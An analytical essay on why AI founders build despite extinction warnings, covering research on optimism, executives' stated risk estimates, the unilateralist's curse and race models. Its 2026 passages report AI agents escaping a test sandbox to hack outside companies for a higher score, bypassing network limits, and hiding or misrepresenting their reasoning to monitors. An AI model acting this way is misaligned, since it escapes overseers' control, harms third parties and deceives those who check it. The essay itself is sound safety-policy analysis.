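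The researchers surveyed 820 inventors and compared them with 300 members of the public. They measured overconfidence by comparing people's predicted scores on a general knowledge test with their actual scores, and optimism as a general expectation that good things will happen. The inventors scored higher on both, but only optimism predicted who would carry on. Among inventors advised to stop, optimists spent 166% more than pessimists. Past spending also mattered, and someone who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000.

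This is the closest match to a founder who hears a warning and builds anyway. It suggests that the trait to look for is general hopefulness, more than a high opinion of one's own abilities. That is a problem for Torres's account, in which people who warned about AGI thought they were clever enough to build it safely. It also lends some support to the idea that a founder could understand Yudkowsky's objections and carry on, expecting things to work out.

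But 71% of the inventors stopped spending money. The center's advice also had a track record, while nobody who warned Altman and Musk had ever seen a superintelligence succeed or fail. So a founder could reasonably give Yudkowsky's advice less weight than an inventor should have given the center's.

Adomdza (2004), in *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, found that inventors who had spent more time on an invention were more likely to discount experts' advice to stop. By Yudkowsky and Soares's account, they spoke to Altman and Musk before OpenAI existed, when the pair had little to lose by listening. Past investment can't explain why that warning failed, though it could help explain why later ones did. Adomdza also found that inventors' decisions were affected by the illusion of control, in which people think they can influence outcomes that don't depend on them. A founder who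 treats "if aligned" as a task might be especially prone to this illusion, because people expect to be able to complete tasks.

### What supposing an outcome does

To follow an "if" clause, a reader has to suppose that something is true. The psychologist Derek Koehler argued in a 1991 review that supposing an outcome will happen, for almost any purpose, makes people more confident that it will. While they treat the outcome as true, they see the problem in a way that fits it, read ambiguous evidence in its favor and look for more evidence that supports it. Some of this effect remains when they later estimate how likely the outcome is.

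In an experiment published by Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues in 1985, students read about a made-up illness that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read that it caused familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others read that it caused symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Half of each group also imagined having the illness and wrote down what it would be like. Everyone then rated how likely they were to catch it. Imagining the familiar symptoms made the illness seem more likely, but imagining the hard-to-picture ones made it seem less likely, apparently because the students took their difficulty in picturing the illness as a sign that they wouldn't catch it.

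This could plausibly explain how "if aligned" would lead builders to discount the danger. A reader can easily imagine a world in which aligned superintelligence has cured cancer, since it looks like the present without the cancer. The catastrophe is harder to imagine. In his 2023 Bankless interview, Yudkowsky described an AI that secretly builds diamond-like bacteria, after which everyone on Earth falls over dead in the same second. If people react as the students did, trying to picture this could make it seem less likely.

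The same mechanism also gives a reason to doubt the claim. The conditional has two "if" clauses, and supposing each in turn should push a reader's estimate of the chance of alignment both up and down. Psychologists often use this as a remedy, asking people to consider the opposite outcome before they judge. A warning that described only the benefits would be far more likely to make alignment seem probable than one that also described everyone's death.

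Founders also have to suppose success for reasons unrelated to any warning, because they can't write a business plan, a pitch or bylaws without imagining that the company works. Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022), in *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, found signs of this effect in real firms. They followed nearly 1,000 small businesses in Utah for 13 months and randomly divided them into three groups. Owners in the first group only answered surveys. Those in the second also saw their own past forecasting errors every month. Those in the third explained what made their business unique, turned this into testable hypotheses, and then tried to test them.

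Owners in the third group could write as much as they liked, and the researchers measured their effort by the length of their answers. Putting more effort into the explanation led owners to overestimate future revenue more, though it also made them less sure that their forecasts were accurate. More effort on the tests reduced the overestimation. The exercise encouraged owners to state contrarian views about their business, so it wasn't a pure test of supposing success, but it resembles what founders do when they tell investors why their company will succeed where others won't. At OpenAI the effect may have been weak, since Sutskever and Brockman admitted in 2017 that they had hardly considered what success would mean.

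### Wishful thinking

Supposing that something will happen can make it seem more likely even when it is unwelcome, as with the illness. Wishful thinking is a separate effect, in which people think something is more likely because they want it. The hopeful builder described earlier, who raises an estimate from 0.85 to 0.95 after dreaming of cures, is a wishful thinker, so the size of this effect matters a great deal.

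Whether people are too optimistic depends on whether they have to predict an outcome or estimate its probability. In a classic experiment, people see how many cards in a deck carry a mark and then predict whether the next card will have one. They predict a marked card more often when it would win them money than when it would lose them money. Krizan and Windschitl's 2007 meta-analysis of such studies found a dependable effect when people had to predict the card, but little evidence of one when they had to state a probability. Asking founders for their estimates might therefore miss much of the bias. A founder could give a probability of 0.85 in a survey and then plan as if the condition were certain to hold. That would still count as discounting the condition, because discounting concerns the probability that people act on. However, these results may not apply to founders, because a wrong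 guess about a card has almost no consequences and starting a company takes years.

Entrepreneurship offers a small chance of a huge reward, and so may building superintelligence, where the reward depends on alignment. Åstebro and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which students and executives chose among lotteries that offered a small chance of a large prize. The experimenters told them the exact probabilities, so nobody could overrate their own skill. General optimism still seemed to explain the appeal of the long shots better than a taste for risk did. This is some of the best evidence that a big prize can lead optimistic people to take a bad bet even when they know the odds.

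Researchers doing field studies can measure how far owners overestimate, but not how much of the error comes from wanting the result. The Utah owners who only answered surveys overestimated the next month's revenue growth by 5% on average, which would compound to about 80% over a year. Experience barely helped, as the typical overestimate was still 4% a month among firms at least seven years old.

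Yang and colleagues also found that the typical owner remembered making no forecasting error. Owners who were shown their actual errors didn't become less optimistic. They blamed outside events, and those who did so most were also the most overoptimistic. The researchers take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which people protect a belief they like. *Biased Calibration* (2024) reports a similar result for 971 entrepreneurs who saw how earlier projects had turned out. The figures should have made them more modest, but they then placed themselves even further above the comparison group.

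One sign of discounting suggested earlier is an estimate that rises after good news but doesn't fall after bad news. Sharot, Korn and Dolan reported such a pattern in 2011. They asked people to estimate their risk of suffering various misfortunes, told them the average risk, and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the average was lower than they had guessed, and less when it was higher.

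Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that this method can make unbiased people look optimistic. One reason is that equally strong news moves an estimate by more points when the estimate starts near 50%. Suppose that good news halves the odds of a misfortune and equally strong bad news doubles them. Someone who starts at 50% and gets the good news drops 17 points, to 33%. Someone who starts at 10% and gets the bad news rises only 8 points, to 18%. Neither is biased, but together they seem to show that people listen more to good news. When Shah and colleagues asked about desirable events, the same method made people look pessimistic. Sharot's group has defended the original result with further tests. Anyone who tracked a founder's estimates over several years would have to allow for the same problem, especially with estimates close to 0% or 100%.

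### Yudkowsky's account of new fields

Yudkowsky has an explanation for overoptimism about alignment that doesn't involve the prize. In the Bankless interview, he said scientific fields usually begin with hopeful people who don't yet know why their problem is hard. They try the obvious ideas, which fail, and then cleverer ones, which also fail. Eventually they become "grizzled old cynics" who understand the difficulty.

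His main example is AI itself. The researchers who planned the field's founding conference at Dartmouth College in the mid-1950s thought ten people could make substantial progress in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. By Yudkowsky's count, the work they had planned for that summer took about 70 years. He thinks people could solve alignment in a similar way if they had 50 years and unlimited attempts. He believes they have neither, because the first team to be badly wrong about a superintelligence will kill everyone, including the people who would have learned from the mistake.

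The long struggle with adversarial examples fits the first half of this account, and so does Yudkowsky's own early change of mind about superintelligence.

Founders aren't always too optimistic. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, dismissed getting useful power from the atom as "moonshine". The first nuclear reactor ran nine years later. People remember the Dartmouth plan partly because it was so wrong, so a fair test would have to include fields whose founders were right or too pessimistic.

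The second half of the account depends on how AI develops. Developers get many attempts with weaker systems because they can survive their mistakes. Yudkowsky has to assume that the lessons from these attempts won't carry over to a system clever enough to hide its goals or resist correction. A sudden jump in capability may leave people no chance to learn in time, but if capability rises slowly, as Christiano expected, each generation of systems will be only a little more dangerous than the last, and people will have more chances.

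Another difficulty is that individuals don't automatically learn pessimism from failure. The Utah owners got feedback every month, yet those whose firms had survived for seven years were still nearly as overoptimistic as the average owner. A scientific field may learn better than a business owner, because colleagues point out one another's errors and newcomers have less reason to defend old ideas. An AI company that keeps its safety research secret would lose some of that advantage. Dai raised a similar concern about Yudkowsky's plan for a small, secretive team.

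If Yudkowsky is right, many founders overestimate the chance of alignment for the same reason the Dartmouth researchers overestimated what they could achieve in a summer. They would then be dissenters in the sense used earlier, rather than hopeful builders. Rewording the warning wouldn't help them much, because they would need to try something and see it fail.

### From shops to superintelligence

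None of these studies measured founders' views of a danger like misalignment, and none focuses on the founders of leading AI labs. They concern revenue, hiring, quiz scores and inventions, where people soon find out whether they were right, whereas founders may not find out whether they were right about alignment until a superintelligence exists.

The losses also fall on different people. When a shop fails, the owner loses savings. Society can still benefit when many people open shops with too much hope, since it keeps the few that do well. Optimism may even help individual companies. Cooper and colleagues thought it could keep owners working through discouraging problems, and *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 199 studies, disputes the common belief that overconfident chief executives hurt their firms' performance. Investors who back hopeful founders may therefore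 be making a sensible choice. But they can spread their money over a hundred startups and write off the failures, which nobody can do with a misaligned superintelligence.

Given these studies, it's reasonable to expect an AI founder's estimate of the chance of alignment to be somewhat too high, even before hearing the founder's reasons. The studies don't show by how much, and they don't connect the excess to the words "if aligned". The shopkeepers, the inventors and the startup founders who were certain of a billion dollars were all hopeful without being told that success would bring paradise and failure would kill everyone.

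## Company leaders who state the danger and keep building

The Canadian inventors who carried on after an expert told them to stop probably thought the expert was wrong. Several leaders of AI companies, however, say publicly that their own technology could kill everyone, and they keep building it. They may be acting as if the odds were better than they say, which would mean they are discounting the "if aligned" condition. Or they may be knowingly taking the risk, or feel that their rivals leave them no choice.

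### The odds they give

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was right and gave his own estimate. Chief executives had made similar statements before.

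| Speaker | Date and occasion | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | January 2023, interview with StrictlyVC | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" |
| Dario Amodei | October 2023, The Logan Bartlett Show | 10% to 25% that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization |
| Elon Musk | March 2024, Abundance Summit | "about 10% or 20% or something like that" that AI ends humanity |
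| Dario Amodei | September 2025, Axios summit | 25% that things go "really, really badly" |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026, post on X | ">10% within the next decade" that AI kills all humans |

Altman gave no number, but he paired his worst case, "lights out", with a best case so good that he found it hard to imagine. Musk said the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one, as someone knowingly taking a risk might. He had founded his AI company, xAI, in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause.

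The figures are hard to compare. Hubinger's 10% covers only human extinction within ten years. Amodei's 25% is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which has no deadline and could include a terrorist attack or a permanent dictatorship, so he isn't necessarily more pessimistic than Hubinger.

It is even harder to work out which number guides a decision. Suppose Amodei's 25% were purely the risk from misalignment, making the chance of alignment 0.75. Under the break-even formula, building would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe were less than three times as bad as the prize is good. Few people would rate human extinction that mildly, so Amodei might seem to be privately relying on better odds.

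That doesn't follow, because 25% is an estimate for the whole world, whoever builds the system. Anthropic's leaders have to decide whether to take part. If the risk is 25% with Anthropic in the field, taking part makes everyone safer if the risk would be 30% without it, and less safe if it would be 22%, however bad the catastrophe. The statements in the table don't include an estimate of the risk without Anthropic.

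People may also say one thing and act on another, as in the card experiments, where wanting an outcome affected people's predictions more than it affected the probabilities they stated. Coxon says many executives soften their language for the press and admit their fear in private, so their public figures may be too low. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate of something unprecedented, and that plenty of serious researchers put the risk far lower.

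Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in the same exchange that more senior employees are generally more concerned. This is evidence against wishful thinking, since senior staff usually have more to gain from the company's success. However, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that several employees of leading AI companies think their executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are. The two accounts may differ because Marks was thinking of senior researchers and the other employees were thinking of chief executives. Both are impressions, and nobody has published a survey of staff concern by rank.

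### Anthropic's "calculated bet"

Anthropic has given the fullest defense of building something one believes is dangerous. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, the company calls its position a "calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who care less.

Amodei (September 2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. He therefore doesn't accept the assumption that a builder who abstains neither gains nor loses anything.

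For the bet to succeed, Anthropic has to make other companies safer too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he expects this "Race to the Top" to work. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Whether Anthropic reduces the danger overall depends on which effect is larger, and Amodei himself judges that the strategy has worked.

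He also rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice". He argues that people can change the size of the risk, so they should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it. This treats "if aligned" as a task, which is consistent with his estimate of 25%, because one can give odds on whether people will do a task well. But people who focus on how to build AI can neglect the question of whether to build it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

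Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Tegmark would have companies hold back until they can show that AGI is safe, whereas Amodei would continue until he is convinced that safety is impossible. Amodei's condition for stopping also concerns only whether a solution exists. In the earlier example, a 0.9 chance that a solution existed left only a 0.38 chance of alignment, and a company could face odds like that without ever meeting his condition.

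Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied the development of stronger models to having adequate safeguards. The Next Web reports that in February 2026 the company abandoned a unilateral commitment in that policy to hold back. This is consistent with either feeling forced by rivals or never having given the safety condition much weight.

There is some evidence that the prize matters to Amodei personally. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the risks, he says he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail and in its "spirit and its nobility". The imaginary hopeful builder, whose estimate rose after months of thinking about cures, might write the same thing.

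But that builder's estimate wouldn't fall after bad news, and Amodei's view did change. In 2023 he thought a slowdown made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning stronger ones. By September 2026 he wanted a slowdown, after seeing AI begin to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents attack outside companies. His stated odds of disaster had not fallen. On this evidence he looks more like a gambler who thinks he can improve the odds, though he may still overrate how much.

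### What the companies did in 2026

The attack that alarmed Amodei became public on 21 July. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

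A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers were treating alignment as uncertain, and they would hardly have asked for such tools if they had put the danger out of their minds. But the statement didn't commit anyone to slow down. OpenAI's endorsement said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

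OpenAI acted sooner than that. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the July attack and early signs that OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for success) for two weeks to improve its security, its monitoring of models' reasoning and its alignment research. It treated "if aligned" as a task, because it stopped to do this work and then carried on.

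In September, another agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September while training was paused, argued that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing with any frontier reinforcement learning. This was the closest OpenAI came to treating alignment as a requirement, and it applied the rule to training as well as release. But OpenAI described full "safety cases" (structured arguments backed by evidence) as an aspiration, and it was still working on the framework. Training resumed three days after publication. OpenAI's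 *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes further reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and then to release.

These pauses count against the strongest version of the claim that competition forces companies to keep building. The Next Web describes a trap in which nobody believes they can stop alone, but OpenAI did stop work on its best models for eleven days. Still, a company that can pause for eleven days may not be able to pause for a year. Anthropic had argued in June, according to Quartz (2026), that a pause by one company would only change who leads. It said a credible slowdown would require several leading companies in different countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another.

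Coxon, who had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, also thinks rivalry explains much of what happens at both companies. He says researchers there see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He doesn't accept this as an excuse. He left the industry and argued that private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. He treats "if aligned" as a requirement and thinks the public should have a say in whether developers have met it.

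Coxon also attributes Anthropic's decision to keep building partly to overconfidence. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports him as saying that Anthropic is racing to get there first because it believes it is the only responsible lab. Amodei denies that this is the strategy, writing that the Race to the Top is not an attempt to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. Coxon worked inside the company, but on training models rather than setting strategy, while Amodei set the strategy and has every reason to describe it favorably.

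*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), published two days before Coxon resigned, quoted a similar judgment by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He thought that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that companies would slow down voluntarily until they had shared safety standards. Hubinger went further, writing that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Neither man treated alignment as something his company had under control. Hubinger's choice to stay differs from a founder's choice to build, since worse odds give an alignment researcher more reason to work on alignment.

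Amodei's September essay followed within days, and *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that other company leaders supported it. Amodei feared that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and he thought that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to take enough time to align their models and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose halting training. His plan still treats alignment as a task to complete, but the company doing the work would no longer be the only judge of whether it is finished.

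At the end of November Anthropic put some of this into practice. It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, whereas Amodei had proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter delay he had said would help. This may be the most that a company feels able to do while its rivals keep going, or it may show that the company gives the danger little weight compared with a commercial lead. Choosing between these readings would require knowing what Anthropic would do if its rivals agreed to stop.

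Six days before that essay, Mills cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Researchers had not found a way to control these models. Some of the models hid their reasoning or gave false explanations of it to satisfy monitors. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

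The companies' staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would make safety a requirement for release but not for building, like the second key that OpenAI's founders planned in 2015. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety rules could slow its releases. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits instead.

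### Whether the warnings are sincere

Asking whether leaders discount the danger assumes that they believe their own warnings. Some critics think that talk of extinction is advertising, because it implies that the technology is powerful enough to do ordinary work well. Others suspect that the companies use the warnings to seek rules that would shut out smaller competitors.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who criticized OpenAI in its first week, replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. His main example is a 62-page record of a discussion between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei discussed his safety team and his hope that AI organizations would cooperate on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey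 of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

Coxon's resignation is further evidence against a marketing motive. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

Alexander's evidence makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell a product, and it fits the claim that the warnings drew people in. In his November essay, Amodei says he joined the field in 2014 for its medical benefits and soon came to understand the risks. But the 2013 discussion shows that he already knew about the danger. He joined anyway, though this doesn't show whether he thought alignment was likely or hoped to make it more likely by working on it.

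Sincere people can also give a danger too little weight. Alexander quotes a New Yorker report about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley presented ways to avoid a catastrophic arms race, such as a coalition of AI labs. He recalls that Greg Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Within about a year of Hedley's hiring, Brockman wrote to Musk that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. If Hedley's memory is right, Brockman could state this condition and still spend a meeting about the danger asking how to win.

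In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's position is objectionable even if his concern is genuine. Anthropic was then winning the race Amodei warned about and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but concludes that the industry shouldn't police itself. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport finds Hubinger's reply more shocking than the resignation that prompted it. If Hubinger means exactly what he wrote, Häggström's objection about consent applies to Anthropic too.

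### Building without the warning

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, built AI in the 2010s without accepting the danger. In July 2017 he called people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" negative and "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. By then Facebook had run a large AI laboratory for more than three years under Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern machine learning. LeCun now runs his own $3 billion AI company and, Alexander notes, still says he isn't worried.

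Zuckerberg expected AI to improve people's lives and dismissed the warning of catastrophe, so we can't explain his investment by saying he heard "if aligned" and ignored the condition. His company still added to the competition. In 2015, OpenAI's founders already counted Facebook's spending among the sums they had to match.

But Facebook is an imperfect comparison, because Zuckerberg wasn't publicly promising to build AGI in the 2010s. DeepMind and OpenAI were, and their founders had taken the warnings seriously. Zuckerberg announced AGI as a goal in January 2024, after ChatGPT's success had shown how much money AGI might make, and set up a superintelligence laboratory the following year.

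## How a race can start when nobody misreads the warning

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI may have discounted the condition "if aligned", but they might have built even if the prize hadn't affected their judgment. Readers of the warning differ in their estimates of the danger, and the person who builds is likely to be one of the most optimistic. A reader who isn't optimistic at all may still build because a rival will.

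### The most hopeful reader builds

Suppose many people read the same warning and estimate the chance that a superintelligence would be aligned. Their estimates average 0.6, which is the true chance. Because the readers have seen different evidence, their estimates form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, so about two-thirds fall between 0.45 and 0.75. If an aligned superintelligence brings a gain of 100 and a misaligned one a loss of 1,000, building looks worthwhile only to readers whose estimate is above 0.91, which is about 1.9% of them.

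If *N* readers are able to build and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − 0.019)^N

which is about 18% for 10 readers and 86% for 100. Among 1,000 readers a builder is practically certain. That builder will typically put the chance of alignment at about 0.95 and expect to gain 45, although the true expected value is 60 − 400 = −340.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. In their model, several people each have the power to start a project that will affect everyone, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the project's value with a random error, equally likely to be too low or too high, and starts the project if the estimate is positive. Because one person is enough to start it, the outcome depends on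 the highest estimate, even if the average is accurate. If the project's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single person would start it 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

The curse resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. It doesn't require greed or wishful thinking.

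A builder who emerges this way is a dissenter, as defined earlier, whose estimate is too high by chance and not because of the prize. Such a builder would be just as likely to appear if the warning had never mentioned cures or riches, provided readers already knew what superintelligence might be worth. The warning's wording matters less than the number of capable people who read it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* could therefore have helped to start a race even if it persuaded most of its readers to be careful, as long as it also reached one rich and unusually hopeful reader.

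The 86% figure assumes that the readers made their mistakes independently, which they probably didn't. Many of the people who worried about AI in the 2000s read the same mailing list and argued with one another. If 100 people all take their estimate from the same essay, they amount to one reader, with a 1.9% chance of building. Sharing evidence also brings estimates closer together. If the standard deviation fell from 0.15 to 0.10, the chance of finding a builder among 100 independent readers would drop to about 9%.

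A careful reader could also correct for the curse on their own. Experienced bidders offer less than they think an item is worth, because they know that winning means everyone else valued it lower. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that someone considering acting alone should likewise ask what the project is worth if everyone else has judged it a mistake. In one version of their model, a sole decision-maker should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above 0, but each member of a group of four should do so only if their estimate is above 1.

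This makes the selected builder harder to defend. An estimate of 0.95 may fit everything the builder has personally seen, but if dozens of equally informed people have looked at the same project and declined, their decisions are also evidence. A builder who ignores them is acting on an estimate that is too high. The students who entered the trivia contest made a similar mistake when they forgot that their opponents had also chosen to play. But the mistake is a failure to consider other people's choices, and the attraction of the prize need not have caused it.

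Bostrom and colleagues' general remedy is for people in this position to defer to the group, even when they privately disagree. Biologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused certain recombinant DNA experiments until a conference the next year could agree on safety rules. A vote is another possibility, but they point out that voters will be too favorable if they include only those who could carry out the project, because people who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. A poll of the heads of AI companies would have this flaw, because it would miss the people whom the warning persuaded to stay out of the industry.

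One objection is that people who act alone have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm historically, perhaps because most people used to be too obedient. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, adds that societies often make good use of overconfident individuals. A drug researcher can safely send a doubtful molecule on for testing, because later trials are meant to catch the side effects. But he thinks the curse does matter for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he says future AI fits all three categories.

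### Building because someone else will

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realized in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and a huge explosion. At first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat understood how dangerous the bomb would be, but he worked on it because he feared Germany would build one. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

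The break-even formula leaves this motive out, because it gives a builder who abstains a value of zero. Suppose instead that a rival will certainly build. A founder thinks her own team has a 0.6 chance of alignment and the rival only 0.5. Her own success would be worth 100 to her. The rival's would be worth 50, since she would share in the cures but not in the profits or the control. A catastrophe costs 1,000 whoever causes it. Then

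building: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −340

leaving it to the rival: 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −475

Both results are terrible, but building is better by 135. She can believe that her company is more likely than not to do well, that it has a 40% chance of killing everyone, and that she should start it right away. Altman reasoned the same way in his first email to Musk, where he assumed that nobody could stop AI and feared Google.

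Of the 135 points by which building beats leaving the field, 105 depend on the founder's belief that she is more careful than her rival. If he were as careful as she is, with the same 0.6 chance, leaving would be worth −370, and building would be better by only 30. The rival may believe that he is the more careful one. If each founder thinks the odds are 0.6 for their own team and 0.5 for the other, at least one of them is wrong.

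The calculation also assumes that the rival quits when the founder enters. Usually he carries on, so two teams compete. Suppose each is equally likely to finish first and only the first system matters. If competition doesn't change how careful either team is, entering is worth the average of −340 and −475, or about −408, which is still better than staying out. But if the race makes both teams hurry and each loses ten percentage points of its chance of alignment, the value of entering falls to −515, which is worse than staying out. The break-even point is a loss of about six points each, or only about 1.4 points if the founder is no more careful than the rival.

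DeepMind stayed in the race after OpenAI entered. It is hard to measure whether OpenAI's entry made both labs less careful, but this argument works only if a founder expected that effect to be very small. Amodei's "Race to the Top" is an answer to this difficulty, because he thinks Anthropic's presence makes its rivals more careful.

### Why a worse catastrophe may not deter anyone

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan shows how even a large danger can fail to stop such a race. If a catastrophe would hit both players equally, whoever caused it, each player counts the same loss under either choice, so the loss doesn't affect the decision.

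The founder with the equally careful rival is an example of this. Her choice is between −340 and −370. If the loss were a million instead of 1,000, it would be between −399,940 and −399,970. The difference is 30 in both cases, because it comes entirely from whether she or the rival collects the prize. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which rational players deploy a system that they expect to do more harm than good. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger, because more deployments would then do more harm than good in expectation, while the incentive to deploy stays the same.

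If Tan is right, even a clear warning about everyone dying could have no effect on someone already racing. He suggests making developers liable for unsafe systems, or sharing the prize so that coming second is less bad. In the example, if the rival's success were also worth 100 to the founder, she would have nothing to gain by entering.

But the catastrophe cancels only if the risk is the same whether or not she enters, and the rival keeps going whatever she does. If her entry makes both teams hurry, it no longer cancels, and each point of lost safety does more expected harm the worse the catastrophe is. Tan assumes that a race is already under way and that the opponent will accelerate by default. That assumption fits AI companies in 2026 better than it fits someone deciding whether to found the first one.

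### How rivals trade safety for speed

The people who warned about superintelligence were studying this problem before OpenAI existed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so caution slows it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

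Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at levels of safety that none of them wants to change alone. When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, that level is

s = μ / (e × n)

for *n* teams, or complete safety if the fraction is above 1. More teams or more hatred means less safety, while a larger μ means more, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

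With full enmity and μ = 2, so that the range of skill is twice what a team can gain by abandoning all precautions, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row. Knowing teams' capabilities raises it too, because a team that learns it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind skimps on safety to stay ahead. Reducing enmity lowers the risk a great deal, from 60% to 20% when enmity is halved among five teams that know nobody's capability.

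Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. If skill matters much more (μ = 10) and teams know only their own capability, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. In that case only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five.

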